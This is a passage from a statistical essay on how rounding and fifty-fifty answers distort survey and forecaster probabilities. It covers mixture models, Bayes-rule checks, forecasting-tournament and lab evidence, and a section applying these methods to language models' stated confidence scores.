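Stated ranges have weaknesses too. People probably round the two ends, so "40 to 70" may be an approximation. Some may give every value they consider possible and others only the values they consider likely, so the question should specify which to give. Respondents who don't understand probability may find two numbers harder to give than one.

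Instead of asking for two numbers, interviewers could use a method that the Health and Retirement Study already uses for income and assets. When people won't state an exact amount, the interviewer asks whether it is above or below a series of thresholds. For a probability, the interviewer might ask whether the chance is above or below 25 percent, then above or below 10 or 50 percent, depending on the answer, and stop when the respondent can't say. This gives a range without having to infer it from answers to other questions.

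## Fitting a mixture of response types

When a survey has collected single numbers rather than ranges, an analyst can still estimate how many of the 50s were fifty-fifty answers by fitting a mixture model. Rounding and fifty-fifty answers both produce 50s, but the model can distinguish them because only rounding also produces extra 0s and 100s. Kleinjans and van Soest built such a model for the Health and Retirement Study. The model's estimates depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of beliefs.

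### From belief to answer

The model starts with an index of how likely a person thinks an event is. The index can be any number, and among people with the same characteristics it follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the index is between 0 and 100, it equals the person's latent belief. If it is below 0, the latent belief is 0 percent, and if it is above 100, the latent belief is 100 percent. A man whose parents are dead might have an index of −40 for receiving an inheritance, which means he is certain that he won't receive one.

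The person then gives no number, answers fifty-fifty, or gives a number based on the latent belief. In the last case, the person rounds to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. The chance of each choice depends on characteristics such as age, education and memory, and on a personal tendency that persists from one interview to the next.

An answer of 50 can therefore arise in six ways. Let F be the share of all respondents who give fifty-fifty answers, and let r₁, r₅, r₁₀, r₂₅ and r₅₀ be the shares who round to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50. Let B(a, b) be the share of latent beliefs between a and b. For people with the same characteristics and tendencies, the probability of observing a 50 is

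P(50) = F + r₁ × B(49.5, 50.5) + r₅ × B(47.5, 52.5) + r₁₀ × B(45, 55) + r₂₅ × B(37.5, 62.5) + r₅₀ × B(25, 75).

An answer of 0 has the same five rounding routes, for beliefs below 0.5, 2.5, 5, 12.5 and 25 respectively, but no F. An answer of 30 has only three routes, since nobody who rounds to multiples of 25 or 50 would give it. An answer of 37 has only one. Fitting the model means finding the shares and the bell curve that make the whole set of observed answers most probable.

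Fifty-fifty answers mattered most on the question that asked working people for the chance that their health would limit their work during the next ten years. The table below applies the formula to Kleinjans and van Soest's estimated shares for 2002. For simplicity, it gives everyone the same bell curve, with the estimated standard deviation of 34 points and an assumed average of 40.

| Route to a 50 | Share of respondents | Beliefs that become 50 | Share of beliefs in that range | Resulting 50s |
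|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to 1 | 1.3% | 49.5–50.5 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Rounds to 5 | 11.9% | 47.5–52.5 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Rounds to 10 | 43.9% | 45–55 | 11.2% | 4.9% |
| Rounds to 25 | 16.3% | 37.5–62.5 | 27.5% | 4.5% |
| Rounds to 50 | 0.0% | 25–75 | 52% | 0.0% |
| Fifty-fifty answer | 22.1% | Any | – | 22.1% |

The routes add up to 32.2 percent, close to the 31.8 percent of respondents who actually said 50. The remaining 4.5 percent of respondents gave no number.

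### What identifies the shares

Each share is estimated from a different feature of the histogram. If nearly all answers are multiples of five, r₁ must be small. If 20, 30 and 40 are much more common than 15, 35 and 45, more people round to 10 than to 5. The share who round to 50 is estimated from the number of answers at 0 and 100, because these people turn every belief below 25 into 0 and every belief above 75 into 100. F is estimated from the answers at 50 that rounding doesn't explain.

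If nobody had given fifty-fifty answers to the health question, rounding would have to explain the 22.1-point surplus of 50s. Only 52 percent of beliefs are between 25 and 75, so about 43 percent of respondents would have to round to 0, 50 or 100. Their rounding would also make about 14 percent of all answers 0 and about 6 percent 100. But 0 and 100 were relatively rare on this question, so the model attributes the surplus to fifty-fifty answers.

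### How likely it is that a 50 is uninformative

Once an analyst has estimated F, the probability that a particular 50 is uninformative follows from Bayes' rule. If q is the share of the other respondents who report 50 after rounding, then

P(uninformative, given a 50) = F / (F + (1 − F) × q).

Suppose that 8 percent of respondents give uninformative fifty-fifty answers (F = 0.08) and 10 percent of the rest also report 50 (q = 0.10). Then 50s make up 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 17.2 percent of answers, and 0.08 / 0.172 = 47 percent of them are uninformative. This share depends as much on q as on F. With the same F, it is 63 percent if q is 0.05 and 30 percent if q is 0.20.

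Other information about a person changes the probability that their 50 is uninformative. In Kleinjans and van Soest's data, people with a persistent tendency to give no number also tended to give fifty-fifty answers. The correlation between the two tendencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.97 across questions, which supports the idea that such a 50 stands in for "don't know". If someone who often skips questions has a 25 percent chance of giving a fifty-fifty answer instead of 8 percent, the probability that their 50 is uninformative rises from 47 to 77 percent.

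The same calculation works for other round numbers. *Economic uncertainty and subjective inflation expectations* (Rossmann, 2019) fitted a simpler mixture to Americans' forecasts of inflation over the next year. It used data from 97,159 people who took part twice in a monthly survey between 1978 and 2017. An estimated 65 percent of answers were exact, 28 percent were rounded to a multiple of five, and 7 percent were "don't know". An answer of 0 or 5 percent had roughly an even chance of being rounded, while nearly all answers of 25 percent were rounded, since few people expect inflation of exactly 25 percent.

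### Results from the Health and Retirement Study

In their working paper, Kleinjans and van Soest used data from 14,584 people interviewed up to seven times between 1994 and 2006. They studied four questions, and the table uses the latest interviews available for each. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Chance of | Answers of 50 | Fifty-fifty answers | Share of 50s that are uninformative | People who round to 50 |
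|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health limiting work within ten years | 31.8% | 22.1% | 70% | 0.0% |
| Working full time after 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 31% | 10.6% |
| Receiving an inheritance within ten years | 3.9% | 0.5% | 14% | 8.9% |
| Leaving at least $10,000 | 6.7% | 0.05% | 1% | 16.1% |

The abstract states that rounding can explain almost all 50s on three of the four questions. This is fair for the two questions about inheritances but too strong for the one about working after 62, where almost a third of the 50s were uninformative by the paper's estimates.

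The kinds of people who gave fifty-fifty answers also varied by question. On the health question, college graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to give one than otherwise similar people who had only finished high school. Older people gave more of them about health but fewer about working after 62 and receiving an inheritance. This makes sense if fifty-fifty answers reflect a lack of knowledge about the subject. A 61-year-old usually knows whether she will still be working at 62, but her future health may be harder to predict than it was at 50.

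Fifty-fifty answers can make real differences between groups look smaller. In a simpler model that took every answer at face value except for the cutoffs at 0 and 100, bad health raised the index for work-limiting problems by 11.7 points, compared with 15.6 in the full model. This gap is about the size one would expect, because about 23 percent of people who gave a number gave a fifty-fifty answer, which has nothing to do with their health. That should shrink a true difference of 15.6 points by about 23 percent, to 12.0.

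Most other results changed little. But in the simpler model, people with jobs seemed more likely to expect an inheritance, by 2.1 points on the index. In the full model, the difference was 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

The published version, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* (2014), covers six questions. Kleinjans and van Soest added the chance that shares will be worth more in a year and the chance of living to 75. As described earlier, most people who answer 50 on either subject say they are unsure when asked. The published conclusion about 50s, that fifty-fifty answers "matter for some of the probabilities", is less one-sided than the working paper's.

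It also finds that allowing for rounding, fifty-fifty answers and missing answers has no large effect on the estimated distribution of beliefs. The effect can be small even though a fifth of respondents give uninformative answers to one of the questions. If the average belief is 40 percent, replacing 22 percent of the answers, all of them 50, with typical beliefs lowers the mean by only 0.22 × (50 − 40) = 2.2 points. If the average belief were 12 percent, the same correction would lower the mean by 8.4 points. These results are therefore not good evidence that fifty-fifty answers are harmless in surveys about unlikely events.

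A related study, *Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference* by De Bresser and van Soest, also found few uninformative fifty-fifty answers, though it found substantial rounding. It modeled how Dutch employees judged their chances of various levels of retirement income. Modeling the way people answered strengthened the links between expectations and personal characteristics, unlike in most of the American results. The model also allowed for other errors, such as mistakes in recalling income, so fifty-fifty answers may have had little to do with the stronger links.

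### Where the estimates depend on assumptions

The most important assumption is the bell curve. F is the gap between the observed number of 50s and the number predicted by the curve and the rounding routes, so it includes anything the curve misses near 50. As with redistribution based on a smooth curve, this includes most answers of 50 from people who sincerely believe the chance is exactly even.

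The model can also underestimate the share of fifty-fifty answers. If more people are truly certain that they will inherit nothing than the curve predicts, the model can fit the extra zeros by increasing the share of people who round to the nearest 50. Those people would also produce some of the 50s, so fewer would be counted as fifty-fifty answers. This may partly explain the low estimates for the two inheritance questions, on which zeros or hundreds were very common.

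The model also assumes that people who round coarsely have beliefs as spread out as those of similar people who round finely. Without this assumption, a small number of answers at 0 and 100 would not rule out rounding to multiples of 50. If everyone who rounds this way had a belief between 25 and 75, they would all answer 50. The model does let coarse rounders have higher or lower beliefs on average.

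A less important simplification is that the mixture applies one rounding step to the whole scale, although Giustinelli and colleagues found that many people round more finely near the ends. Precise answers such as 3 therefore lead it to underestimate how coarsely people round near 50, and to overestimate F. The effect is probably small on the health question. Even if everyone classed as rounding to 1 or 5 had rounded to 10 in the middle of the scale, the predicted 50s would rise by only 0.8 points.

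Estimates of how many people round to 50 and how many give fifty-fifty answers can change when a model includes personal characteristics. Kleinjans and van Soest fitted the same answers about working after 62 with and without them. Without them, an estimated 4.8 percent of respondents rounded to 50 and 6.2 percent gave fifty-fifty answers. With them, the estimates were 10.6 and 4.5 percent, and the estimated share of 50s that were uninformative fell from 42 to 31 percent.

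In small groups, the estimated fifty-fifty share can be zero, as it was for Hispanic respondents on receiving an inheritance and for people without children on leaving one. When rounding alone would produce at least as many 50s as a group gave, the best-fitting F is zero, though some people in the group may still have had no idea. On leaving at least $10,000, the estimated share for the whole sample was 0.05 percent, or about five of the 10,301 people in the latest interviews. With a share this small, most estimates of how education, income or health affects it were too imprecise to use.

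An analyst with one question from a single survey has even less to work with. Apart from missing answers, which are visible, the analyst has to estimate seven unknowns from one histogram: the center and spread of the bell curve, four rounding shares (the fifth follows from the others) and F. Repeated interviews help separate lasting habits from one-off answers, but a repeated 50 is still ambiguous. Someone who says 50 in every interview may never have had any idea, or may always have thought the chance was about even.

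Finally, only a 50 can be uninformative in this model. Using a contradiction test, Gouret found that many uninformative answers were numbers other than 50, and objects that such a restriction can misclassify answers. For example, the model would treat an uninformative answer of 20 as a belief between 15 and 25 at the widest.

Answers to follow-up questions seem to conflict with the low estimates for three of the four questions, but much of the gap may arise because the two methods count different things. Someone who thinks her chance of working after 62 is between 30 and 70 percent might say 50 and then tell an interviewer that she is unsure. The mixture can class that 50 as coarsely rounded, so an analyst should not use the share of people who say they are unsure as an estimate of F.

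### Reporting the mode of an uncertain belief

Kleinjans and van Soest's model doesn't explain why people give fifty-fifty answers. Hudomiet and Willis (2012), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, derive these answers from how uncertain people are about the probability. They build on the idea, described earlier, that people consider many possible values for a probability and report the most plausible one.

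Suppose a man judges his chance of reaching 80 from 18 similar people he has known, of whom 3 reached that age. If he started with no opinion, his belief becomes a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 100 percent whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here α is 3 + 1 = 4 and β is 15 + 1 = 16. The curve's mean and mode (its highest point) are

mean = α / (α + β) = 4 / 20 = 20 percent

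mode = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2) = 3 / 18 = 17 percent.

The mode is the share of people he has known who reached 80, which is easier to work out than the mean. Hudomiet and Willis assume that people report the mode, perhaps after rounding.

The sum α + β measures how precise the belief is. If α is below 1 and β above 1, the curve is highest at 0, and the person says 0. In the reverse case, the person says 100. If both are below 1, the curve peaks at both 0 and 100, so there is no single most plausible value. Hudomiet and Willis assume that the person then says 50 to mean "God only knows." People with the same mean belief of 20 percent can therefore give very different answers.

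| α | β | Precision (α + β) | Mean belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% | 17 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 50 |

In this model, people whose belief has a mean of 20 percent answer 50 when its precision is below 1.25 and 0 when its precision is between 1.25 and 5. Low precision can therefore produce both answers, whereas in Kleinjans and van Soest's model a 0 is always an exact or rounded belief.

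Hudomiet and Willis fitted their model, in which people report the mode of their beliefs, to 13,038 people's estimates of their chances of surviving at least another decade or so. It reproduced the heaps well, with about 25 percent of simulated answers at 50 and about 10 percent each at 0 and 100. A version in which people report the mean could not reproduce them. At old ages, the mode version also came somewhat closer to actual death rates, although both versions were far too optimistic.

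The model estimates precision mostly from how often a group says 0, 50 or 100. At the 25th percentile of estimated precision, everyone gives one of these three answers. But below a precision of 1, the data contain almost no information about the shape of beliefs. Hudomiet and Willis acknowledge that the estimates in that range come from assuming that precision follows a lognormal distribution, and that possibly nobody has U-shaped beliefs. People who say 50 might instead consider every probability equally plausible.

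The dementia survey's evidence about zeros, described earlier, is another reason for caution. The fitted model also implies that people have more precise beliefs about their long-run than their short-run survival. This surprising result may mean that the share of round answers is a poor measure of precision.

A good fit alone can't show which explanation of the responses is correct. *An interpretation of focal point responses as non-additive beliefs* also reports a very good fit, but with a different explanation, in which a person's probabilities for an event and for its opposite need not add up to 100 percent.

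### Changes needed for language models

A mixture for language models needs a different uninformative answer. On test questions, the suspected habitual values are 90, 95 and 100, and they differ from one model to another. Let h be the share of a language model's answers that come from habit, and c the share of those habitual answers that are 95. Then

P(95) = h × c + (1 − h) × P(a belief that rounds to 95).

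A histogram of AI confidences separates these two parts even less well than a histogram of people's answers does. Habitual values lie near the top of the scale, where accurate confidences would often lie too, so a bell curve gives little guidance on how many 95s to expect. The answers also take few values. In Dai and Wang's tests, three numbers account for 92 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidences, so the histogram gives little more than three facts for estimating at least seven unknowns.

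However, researchers know which of the model's answers were right, and they can add this to the mixture. If a model states 95 regardless of the question, those answers should be right about as often as its answers in general. The 95s that reflect a real judgment should be right more often. If A is the accuracy of the answers that reflect judgment, then

habitual share of the 95s = (A − accuracy at 95) / (A − overall accuracy).

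GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of the answers it gave with a confidence of 95, and on 81 percent overall. If its real 95s are right 95 percent of the time, the habitual share is (95 − 85) / (95 − 81) = 71 percent. Gemini was right on 79 percent of the answers it gave with a confidence of 100, and on 78 percent overall. The table shows how the results change with A.

| Accuracy when the number reflects judgment (A) | Habitual share of GPT-5.2's 95s | Habitual share of Gemini's 100s |
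|---|---|---|
| Equal to the stated confidence | 71% | 95% |
| 90% | 56% | 92% |
| 85% | 0% | 86% |

The estimate for GPT-5.2 depends almost entirely on an assumption, because an overconfident model that judges every question could produce the same figures. Gemini's estimate depends on it much less, since its scores of 100 are such weak evidence of whether an answer is right. Even for Gemini, the calculation can't distinguish a habit of answering 100 from a sincere judgment that happens to contain no information. A developer who only wants to know how informative a 100 is doesn't need that distinction.

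The repeated interviews also need a replacement, because a language model is a single respondent that answers thousands of questions. An analyst should fit a separate mixture to each model and measure each question repeatedly, instead of each person. The part of the latent belief that represented a person's lasting tendency then represents a lasting property of the question, such as its difficulty for that model.

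Running the same prompt again gives no new measurement if the model is deterministic. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that identical inputs then produce identical internal computations, whereas a person's perception of the same stimulus varies each time. Raising the temperature makes the answers vary, but every run draws from the same token probabilities. A hundred runs would estimate those probabilities more precisely but wouldn't show whether a high probability of answering 95 comes from habit or judgment.

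Changing the wording or the scale is more useful, because it can disturb a habit without changing the question or the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asked models for a probability from 0 to 1, 0 to 100 percent, or 0 to 10, and in other prompts asked for "confidence" instead. Larger models gave more stable confidences across these prompts.

Suppose a model rates its confidence in the same answer as 95 on a 0–100 scale and 9 on a 0–10 scale that allows only whole numbers. If it rounded the first number to the nearest five, its belief was between 92.5 and 97.5 percent. If it rounded the second to the nearest whole number, its belief was between 85 and 95 percent. A belief between 92.5 and 95 percent could produce both numbers. If the second number had been 8, which covers 75 to 85 percent, no single belief could have produced both. Either the new scale would have changed the model's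 judgment, or at least one number would not have been a rounded belief.

To allow for the first possibility, the mixture needs a separate adjustment for each prompt, much as Kleinjans and van Soest included one for each round of interviews. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labeled 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs, three times each, and six of the designs asked for confidence. All seven models stated lower confidence when they received the tweets in batches of six than one at a time. Without an adjustment, the mixture could misclassify this general shift as a change in habit.

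The mixture also needs a separate share of missing answers for each model. In the same experiment, 98.1 percent of the labels came with a usable confidence, but one model accounted for 73.5 percent of the missing confidences. When a person gives no number, it often suggests that they don't know, but gaps so concentrated in one model may only mean that it had trouble following the requested format.

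## What resolved human forecasts show about rounding

A mixture model depends on an assumed bell curve, and the interval reading depends on assumed rounding habits. Analysts can test such assumptions when they know which events happened.

### How outcomes can test a reading

If we take forecasts at face value, events given a 70 percent chance should happen 70 percent of the time. Under the interval reading, a 70 from someone who rounds to the nearest ten covers beliefs from 65 to 75 percent, so the events should happen at a rate in that range. Both predictions assume the beliefs are calibrated. If the events happen only 55 percent of the time, either the forecasters were overconfident or the range is too narrow, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

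In the middle of the scale, exact forecasts are hard to tell from rounded ones, because beliefs that people round up to 70 percent roughly cancel out those they round down. Forecasts at the ends of the scale are more informative. Suppose forecasters give 300 events a 0 percent chance and 6 of them happen. If the forecasts were exact, none should have happened, but a rate of 2 percent is consistent with forecasters rounding to the nearest ten, since they would report beliefs between 0 and 5 percent as 0.

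If someone has no idea, their 50 is unrelated to the event. Events with such 50s should therefore happen about as often as events in general, a frequency called the base rate. Let f be the share of 50s that are uninformative, and assume that the other 50s are calibrated. Then

observed rate at 50 = (1 − f) × 50 + f × base rate

f = (50 − observed rate) / (50 − base rate).

With a base rate of 20 percent and an observed rate of 35 percent, f is 15/30, or one half. A mixture model estimates the same share from the histogram alone, so outcomes provide an independent check on that estimate.

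Redistribution can also be tested against outcomes, but only by comparing averages. Suppose 200 of 1,000 forecasts are 50s, and the event happens in 70 of those 200 cases and in 130 of the other 800. The base rate is 20 percent and f is again one half. If the other 800 forecasts are calibrated, they average 16.25 percent, and the face-value mean of all 1,000 is 23 percent. Redistributing the 100 surplus 50s in proportion to the other answers lowers the mean to 19.6 percent, close to the 20 percent of events that happened.

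The estimate of f is sensitive to its assumptions. If the events that people know nothing about happen 30 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, f is 75 percent. If events with sincere 50s happen only 40 percent of the time, f is 25 percent. Even if every assumption holds, with 200 fifties the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. If the base rate is 50 percent, the test can't work, because informative and uninformative 50s would come true equally often.

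Comparing forecasts of 50 percent with nearby forecasts helps with the second problem. Suppose events given a 40 percent chance happen 38 percent of the time, and events given a 60 percent chance happen 57 percent of the time. Ordinary miscalibration would then put the rate at 50 near 47.5 percent. A rate of 35 percent would be well below that, and replacing 50 with 47.5 in the formula gives f = 45 percent.

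### What rounding costs

Suppose that a forecaster's belief p is calibrated but she reports a rounded number r. The event happens with probability p, so her expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)².

The first term on the right is the score she would expect if she reported p. Rounding therefore adds (p − r)², the square of the rounding error. When she rounds to steps of width h, the error lies between −h/2 and h/2. If all errors in that range are equally common, the average squared error is h²/12.

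The last column of the table compares this penalty with 1/6 (about 0.167), the average score of a calibrated forecaster whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

| Rounding to the nearest | Added to the Brier score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.0052 | 3.1% |
| 50 (only 0, 50 and 100) | 0.0208 | 12.5% |

Rounding to tens thus costs a calibrated forecaster almost nothing, while using only 0, 50 and 100 costs 25 times as much.

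Unlike the Brier score, the logarithmic score heavily penalizes rounding a small probability to 0. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.69 whether or not the event happens. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 1 percent chance and rounds this to 0. Her expected Brier score rises by only 0.0001, but her expected logarithmic score becomes infinite, because the event might happen and −ln(0) is infinite.

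Replacing 0 with a tiny number keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty grows without limit as that number shrinks. Her expected score worsens by 0.014 if she reports 0.1 percent, 0.036 if she reports 0.01 percent, and 0.059 if she reports 0.001 percent. Each further tenfold cut adds about 0.023. Researchers who use this score have to choose a replacement for 0, and their choice affects the results.

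Rounding can improve forecasts that aren't calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 97 percent about events that happen 90 percent of the time. Her error adds 0.07² = 0.0049 to her Brier score. Changing each 97 to 93 would cut that to 0.0009. So when a test finds no loss from rounding, the reason may be that the forecasters were overconfident, not that their exact numbers held no extra information.

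### Geopolitical forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when rounded. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. On average, they made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed.

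The researchers divided the scale into ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. With three equal ranges, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3 percent. They also tried two equal ranges, seven equal ranges, and the seven unequal ranges that US intelligence agencies assign to phrases such as "even chance" (45 to 55 percent). These unequal ranges are narrow at the ends of the scale. For each question, the researchers calculated the percentage change in a group's average Brier score. The table shows the median change across questions.

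| Forecasters | Seven official ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding forecasts from untrained people working alone to seven equal ranges made them only slightly less accurate. Rounding reduced accuracy much more for superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers each year.

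The mean changes look larger. For superforecasters, the mean loss was 40.4 percent with seven equal ranges and 562 percent with two. Much of this comes from dividing by very small Brier scores. A forecaster who says 1 percent about an event that doesn't happen has a score of 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to 7.1 percent, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises the score to 0.0051, which is about 50 times as high but only 0.005 more.

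Rounding forecasts to the midpoint of a range could also reduce accuracy just because the forecasts cluster at one end of the range, even if the differences between them contained no information. Friedman and colleagues checked this by replacing forecasts with the average forecast in each range instead of the midpoint, and their findings held, so differences within a range did help to predict outcomes. For the best forecasters, this supports taking a number at face value or reading it as a narrow interval. For untrained individuals, rounding to ranges 14 points wide reduces accuracy so little that accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer the exact number.

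Precision mattered most near the ends of the scale. When the researchers replaced superforecasters' numbers with the midpoints of seven equal ranges, the median loss was 32.2 percent for forecasts in the lowest and highest ranges but 1.0 percent for those near 50. This fits the 2018 version of the interval reading, in which people have a separate rounding type for the tails. But part of the contrast comes from the method, because 50 is the midpoint of the middle range and so a forecast of 50 doesn't change.

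Among all forecasters, rounding improved the median Brier score by 0.5 percent and the logarithmic score by 7.5 percent in the ranges nearest 0 and 100 percent, probably because forecasters were overconfident there. About 19 percent of forecasts were 0 or 100, which the researchers changed to 1 and 99 to avoid infinite logarithmic scores. Lower scores are better, and when an event happens, the logarithmic score is 4.6 for a forecast of 1 percent and 2.6 for a forecast of 7.1 percent. In the same ranges, rounding worsened superforecasters' logarithmic scores by a median of 55 percent, so their very low numbers were usually justified.

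The study can't show whether people who answered 50% meant it, because rounding changes their scores by the same amount either way. When forecasts are rounded using three or seven equal ranges, 50% stays at 50%. With two ranges, the researchers moved each 50% at random to 25% or 75%, which worsens its average score from 0.25 to 0.3125 whether or not the event happens.

The study by Friedman and colleagues can't show how much information forecasters lost by rounding in the first place, because it measured only the information that remained in the numbers they wrote down. About 49 percent of those numbers were multiples of ten, and another 25 percent were other multiples of five. A forecaster who believed 63 percent but wrote 60, for example, had already discarded the difference.

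### Does the last digit contain information?

Several analyses of the tournament suggest that the best forecasters benefit from fine distinctions. *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, Collins's summary of a book about the tournament, reports that forecasters who used only multiples of ten percent were less accurate than those who used multiples of five, who were less accurate than those who used single percentage points. But skilled forecasters may choose finer numbers, so this doesn't show that finer numbers cause better forecasts.

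For each person, Friedman and colleagues found the smallest number of equal ranges into which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 ranges, each about 9 points wide. A man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster needed about 3.6. One hour of training in probability added about 0.7 ranges. People who more often used numbers other than multiples of ten did not need significantly more ranges, once the analysis accounted for accuracy, training and effort. This gives some reason to doubt that writing 63 instead of 60 in itself makes a forecast more informative.

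*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) tested rounding forecasts to the nearest 5, 10 and 33 percentage points. Rounding to the nearest 10 made superforecasters' Brier scores significantly worse, while two other groups' scores got worse only with rounding to the nearest 33. The meaning of these thresholds is disputed. One could conclude that superforecasters can't distinguish probabilities less than five points apart, and that other people can't distinguish those less than ten apart.

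Critics of this conclusion point out that a loss can be real but too small to detect. The formula for the expected loss from rounding supports them. When a forecaster rounds 72 to 70, her score gets worse if the event happens but better if it doesn't, so chance variation in outcomes makes the average loss hard to detect. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly over the scale, the expected loss reaches twice its standard error only after about 32/h² independent forecasts, where h is the rounding interval as a probability. That is 3,200 forecasts for rounding to tens (h = 0.1) and 12,800 for rounding to fives (h = 0.05). Pooling many people's forecasts of the same event helps because their rounding errors partly cancel out, but a test on one person's few hundred forecasts will usually miss the loss.

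Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people who answered more questions needed more ranges, which may be because they had learned from practice or because more data makes smaller losses in accuracy detectable. The 11.3 ranges are therefore better understood as a minimum than as the number of categories a superforecaster can distinguish.

Critics also doubt that people think in fixed categories. Suppose a forecaster is torn between 10 and 15 percent and gives 10 a weight of 60 percent and 15 a weight of 40 percent. Her best single number is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 percent. Rounding it to 10 discards the weight she gave to 15, even if she could never tell a 12 percent event from a 13 percent one.

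The size of the loss also depends on the score and on how close the forecast is to 0 or 100, so no single number of points can describe a forecaster's precision across the whole scale. On balance, the critics are right that rounding tests set only a lower limit on the information in a forecast, but the information these tests miss probably improves a typical forecaster's Brier score very little.

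### Professional economic forecasters

Even professional forecasters round their probabilities. *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters* (Clements, 2021) examined the probabilities that 127 US forecasters gave for a fall in economic output between 1981 and 2019. About 85 percent of the forecasts for the current quarter were multiples of five, and more than half were multiples of ten.

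Rounded forecasts tended to be less accurate. Clements compared each forecaster's accuracy scores in quarters when they gave a multiple of ten, other than 0, with their scores in other quarters. Of the 36 forecasters with enough data, 22 were significantly less accurate when they rounded their forecasts of the current quarter, and 10 were significantly less accurate when they rounded their forecasts for a year ahead.

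Part of this difference comes from how Clements defined rounding. The comparison counts 0 as unrounded, along with numbers such as 2 and 3, while the lowest rounded number is 10. Output seldom falls, so low probabilities of a fall usually score well. When Clements counted 0 as rounded, the number of forecasters with a significant difference dropped by more than half. The zeros were usually accurate, which suggests that most reflected a real belief that a fall was very unlikely.

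Clements then tried to separate the effect of rounding from that of poor forecasting. The forecasters also forecast output growth, and past surveys show what probability of a fall in output usually accompanied a given growth forecast. From this, Clements calculated an unrounded probability for each forecaster, using only information available at the time. For current-quarter forecasts, the calculated probabilities were more accurate than the stated ones for 27 of the 36 forecasters, and over 10 percent more accurate for 16 of them.

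Rounding doesn't explain the whole difference. When Clements simulated forecasters who used their information efficiently and then rounded some of their probabilities to the nearest 10 percent, their Brier scores worsened by less than half a percent. This agrees with the formula above, which gives a 0.5 percent increase when calibrated forecasters round every answer this way. Most of the difference must therefore come from forecasters failing to use what they knew.

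Clements' results support taking ordinary rounded numbers at face value when predicting events, since undoing the rounding would barely improve the Brier score. But in the same simulations, the calculated probabilities were often much closer than the rounded ones to what the forecasters believed, so the results don't support treating rounded numbers as exact beliefs. An analyst who wants to know whether a forecaster's belief rose from 11 to 14 percent can't ignore rounding.

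Clements also fitted a simple mixture model with two types of forecaster, one that rounds to multiples of five and one that uses any whole number. It assigned 59 percent of responses to the rounding type, whose underlying forecasts were more spread out. But Clements didn't test these shares against outcomes, and the model has no separate category for fifty-fifty answers.

### Laboratory tests with known probabilities

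In a laboratory, researchers can tell people the true probability and see what they report, so they don't have to infer beliefs from outcomes. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), Theo Offerman and colleagues gave 93 subjects known probabilities between 5 and 100 percent and scored their reports with a version of the Brier score. Offerman and Palley note in *Lossed in translation* (2015) that subjects reported one half 15.3 percent of the time, when truthful answers would have produced it only 5 percent of the time. At least two thirds of those reports therefore came from subjects who knew the probability wasn't one half.

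These subjects can't have said 50 because they didn't know the chances. Offerman and Palley's explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Under one version of the scoring rule, a subject who reports r receives

1 − 4(1 − r)² if the event happens, and 1 − 4r² if it doesn't.

A report of 50 percent pays 0 whether or not the event happens. A report of 70 percent pays 0.64 if the event happens and −0.96 if it doesn't. Someone who knows that the chance is 70 percent would earn 0.7 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.16 on average by saying so. But in an example from Offerman and Palley's model, a loss-averse person values that honest report at about −0.17 because she gives losses more weight than gains. She values a report of 60 percent at about −0.05 and a report of 50 percent at 0, so she reports 50 percent.

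Offerman and Palley tested this idea by shrinking the losses in the payment table. The change eliminated the excess of 50s, and reports came close to the true probabilities. This is good evidence that the payments had caused most of the excess.

On this account, these 50s come mainly from people with moderate beliefs, so they are best read as wide intervals around 50. An analyst who redistributes them should move them to nearby values such as 40 and 60, rather than spread them in proportion to all other answers. The outcome test for fifty-fifty answers could also fail to detect them. If equal numbers of people with beliefs of 40 and 60 percent say 50, half of the events will happen, just as if everyone had meant 50.

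The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary surveys, where nobody loses money for a wrong probability. It is more relevant to forecasting contests that pay or rank people by their Brier scores, since some participants may choose 50 to be safe. It also shows that a surplus of 50s doesn't prove that people have no idea.

### Comparing the three methods

No study has tested redistribution, the interval reading and a mixture model against the outcomes of the same set of human forecasts. The closest evidence comes from Hudomiet and Willis, who compared both versions of their survival model with deaths over the following eight years. In one version, people report the mean of their beliefs, which is close to a face-value reading. In the other, they report the mode, which allows for uninformative 50s.

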